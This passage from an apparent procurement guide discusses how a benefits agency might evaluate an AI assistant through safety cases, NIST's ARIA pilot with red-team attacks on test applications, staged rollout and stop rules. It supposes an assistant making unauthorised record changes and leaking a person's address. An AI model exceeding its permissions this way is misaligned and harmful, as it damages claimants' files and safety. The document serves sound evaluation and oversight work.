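A vendor can game a safety case by choosing an easy comparison or a circular argument. One type of argument in the paper's classification is that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks." If the vendor wrote the framework, this amounts to a promise from the vendor. The agency should therefore write the main claims itself and specify the evidence it will accept for each.

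The largest cost of a safety case is expert time. Lee and colleagues note that language models can speed up drafting but do not reliably provide accurate, traceable evidence without human review. A vendor could therefore produce a 200-page safety case cheaply, and the agency would have to pay an expert to find any weak arguments in it. Each significant update to the system may also invalidate part of the case. The researchers propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check safety cases and keep them in a shared registry, which would spare agencies from repeating each other's work.

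Two safety cases are hard to compare fairly. If one vendor blocks access to addresses and another relies on tests, their arguments can't be measured on a common scale. The agency can still require both vendors to support the same claims. If a claim is about something testers can count, such as unauthorised changes, the agency can require both to use the same benchmark as evidence.

In a prize-winning project for a 2024 course on AI governance, Nicolai argued that governments could use safety cases without changing their procurement frameworks. That seems right, because an agency can ask for a document in any solicitation, though finding staff who can judge the document is much harder.

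### Assessments built for one organisation

An agency can also design an assessment around its own questions. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026) is a draft method for doing this. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

Marks names the framework's four stages, which the benefits agency might apply like this:

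| Stage | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Officials want to know whether people claiming after a death understand what to do next |
| Define and construct | They decide to measure understanding instead of the quality of the text, and plan sessions with 60 volunteers |
| Apply and measure | Each volunteer asks the assistant for help with an imaginary death, then explains which form to send and by when |
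| Synthesise and interrogate | Officials ask what the results support and whom they left out, such as people too upset to volunteer |

In NIST's terms, an assessment uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Here the sessions might be an Event, and a program that searches the transcripts for wrong deadlines might be a Tool.

An assessment with volunteers can reveal failures that an answer key would miss. For example, all 60 replies might be correct, but 15 of the 60 volunteers might still send the wrong form because the right one appeared in the fourth paragraph. A benchmark would record 60 passes, even though a quarter of the volunteers would have lost time or money in real life.

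#### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried a similar combination of methods in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Mark Przybocki, who heads a NIST division, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance. He said human testers can reveal effects that nobody knew about in advance.

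Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the pilot. Five organisations submitted seven applications, each for one or more of three tasks:

- TV Spoilers: the application discusses a series without revealing the plot. This stands in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- Meal Planner: it suggests meals that fit a person's diet. This stands in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias.
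- Pathfinder: it helps plan a trip. This stands in for the risk that a model confidently states something false.

The testers sent each application a fixed set of prompts, such as a request for hamburgers suitable for a coeliac patient. People then attacked the applications, for example by trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Others used the applications as ordinary customers would and filled in a questionnaire. An application broke the rules if it released forbidden information or withheld permitted information.

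Seven annotators made 1,582 sets of judgements on 508 conversations. The four who assessed risk often found it difficult. In the first round, they chose "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 answers (15%) about whether a rule had been broken. This suggests that annotators need detailed rules and practice before a benefits agency uses their verdicts to decide a contract.

NIST then combined the annotations and questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) gives these examples:

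| Test | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Attacks | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so scores cannot be compared across columns. In the first two columns, the fixed prompts gave the lowest risk score, which suggests that human testers found problems the prompts did not. For the meal planner, the fixed prompts gave by far the highest score. The pilot used only 16 fixed prompts across all three tasks, so this is weak evidence about benchmarks in general.

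Users and annotators also disagreed about ordinary use of the trip planner, which got a risk score of 1.67 from the users' answers and 3.06 from the annotators' labels. People may be happy with a confident answer that an annotator marks down. The benefits agency should collect both users' answers and annotators' labels, because a claimant who has just received the wrong deadline may leave the conversation satisfied.

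In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three results. If NIST had averaged them instead, the meal planner would have scored 4.2 instead of 6.3. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, called a measurement tree. Each level summarises the one below, so a reader can trace a high score back to the judgements that caused it. Greenberg and colleagues consider the trees better for describing systems than for comparing them directly, because the method does not yet capture uncertainty well.

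#### Cost, gaming and comparison

Human testing is expensive. In an early overview of ARIA, NIST expected that field tests might involve several thousand people. The benefits agency could manage with fewer if it asked a narrow question. Suppose 10% of people misunderstand one vendor's assistant and 20% misunderstand another's. The agency would need about 200 volunteers for each product to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At an hour each, the sessions would take 400 hours, plus the time to assess the answers.

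Testing with volunteers is of little use for measuring rare failures. If 5% of their conversations included a request to change a record, 400 conversations would contain only 20 such requests, compared with 9,200 in the benchmark specified earlier for the benefits assistant.

The buyer can game a tailor-made assessment as easily as the vendor can. Officials who already prefer one product could leave out the languages it handles badly, or choose an average that hides its worst result. Publishing the assessment plan and the rule for combining scores before bids arrive would make this harder, but officials should still keep the exact tasks secret. NIST planned to publish anonymised conversations after each series of evaluations, according to its *ARIA Design Document*. This would help researchers but might also help vendors prepare for the next series.

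An agency can compare products fairly within one competition if it gives every product the same tasks and assigns volunteers at random. Comparisons between agencies usually aren't fair, because each agency has tested something different. ARIA does not certify products, so a vendor could not use a good score as general approval. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations. If several benefits agencies used it to agree on one set of tasks, they would in effect create a common benchmark with human participants.

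### Staged deployment

The agency can also introduce the assistant gradually and stop if something goes wrong. It might start with 1% of claimants for three months, continue with 10% for another three, and then include everyone. This table shows what would happen if the assistant made unauthorised changes in 0.2% of requests:

| Share of claimants | Requests to change a record in three months | Expected unauthorised changes | Chance of at least one |
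|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10% | 1,250 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Everyone | 12,500 | 25 | Almost 100% |

During the 10% stage, a clerk could check every change in about 42 hours. The agency would probably see the problem after it had harmed two or three claimants, instead of 25. Because this stage involves real people and files, the agency might also discover the two meanings of code "S", which no test item covered.

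Like a short pilot, the early stages give poor evidence about harm that is rare or hard to see. If people made 1,000 attempts a year to obtain an address, only about 25 would occur during the 10% stage. Even if the assistant disclosed the address in 2% of attempts, there would be a 60% chance of no disclosure during that stage. If one occurred, the victim might never find out how her former partner got her address. The agency should therefore require a pass on the benchmark before the first claimant uses the assistant.

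#### When to stop

A right to stop is useful only if the agency decides in advance when to use it. New York kept its chatbot online long after reporters had exposed its errors. The benefits agency could decide to suspend record changes if clerks find four or more unauthorised ones during the 10% stage. This rule would lead to a suspension about 4% of the time if the assistant's rate of unauthorised changes were exactly at the 0.1% limit, about 24% of the time at 0.2%, and about 87% of the time at 0.5%. Because the rule would usually miss an assistant at twice the limit, getting through this stage without a suspension does not replace meeting the benchmark's stricter limit.

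The person with the power to stop the system should not need the vendor's consent and should not be the official who promised the launch date. The agency also has to keep enough clerks to take over, so it will save little money in the first six months.

Lee and colleagues' continuous-evolution pattern connects this approach to a safety case. After each update, the vendor must show that it can restore the old version, that the new one is not significantly worse, and that measurements from live use stay within preset limits. If they do not, the claim that the system is safe no longer holds, and the agency has a documented reason to stop.

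#### Incident reports

Incident reports help most when agencies share them. If a failure occurs in about one of every 20,000 conversations, a town with 20,000 conversations a year would see it about once a year and might dismiss it as a clerk's mistake. Fifty such towns that pooled their reports would have about 50 cases a year and could recognise the pattern.

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. A vendor can lower it by hiding the complaint button or defining an incident narrowly. If an agency rewards low numbers, its own staff may stop reporting problems. Agencies should use reports to discover new kinds of failure, and random samples of conversations to estimate how common each kind is.

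Vendors can also use a more expensive model or assign extra engineers in the early stages, treating them as a demonstration. The agency should record the configuration and repeat its checks after the last stage. It should also avoid choosing only confident volunteers for the first stage, because they may notice and correct mistakes that would harm other claimants.

Staged deployment can compare two vendors fairly if the agency randomly assigns claimants to their products. But the agency would have to connect both products to its records and train clerks on both, which few agencies could afford. Most will stage only the product they have already bought, so the results will come too late to affect the award.

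### Matching the evidence to the purchase

For the benefits assistant, the agency can use each kind of evidence to answer a different question. The benchmark shows whether known, countable failures are below their limits, and lets the agency compare bidders. A safety case explains why the assistant cannot do certain things at all. Tests with volunteers show whether people understand its replies, and early deployment then reveals problems nobody anticipated. A good result on one should not make up for a bad result on another. If the assistant passes the benchmark but a quarter of volunteers send the wrong form, the agency should get the replies fixed before launch.

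Few purchases justify all of this work. The combinations below are suggestions, based mainly on what a system can do and how easily someone can correct its mistakes.

| Purchase | Main evidence | What the benchmark contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A program that reads postcodes from forms | A benchmark drawn from the agency's old forms | Nearly all the evidence |
| A writing aid for staff, with no access to files | Common benchmark results and a short staff trial | A cheap way to exclude weak products |
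| A public chatbot that explains rules but cannot open files | Human testers, including people with limited English, then staged deployment | Rates of wrong answers and needless refusals |
| A fraud-scoring model that the vendor retrains every month | The same test for each version, and random checks of the people it flags | A comparison between versions and between groups of people |
| An assistant that can change records | A benchmark, a safety case, and staged deployment with clerks checking changes | A condition for entering the competition and for starting the first stage |
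| A system that scores tenders or makes other judgements with no agreed right answer | A safety case that compares it with the current human process | Tests of checkable parts, such as whether it notices a missing document |
| Any system that could cause rare, irreversible harm | A safety case showing that the system lacks the necessary access, and attacks by experts | A check that the block works, but no proof of a one-in-a-million limit |
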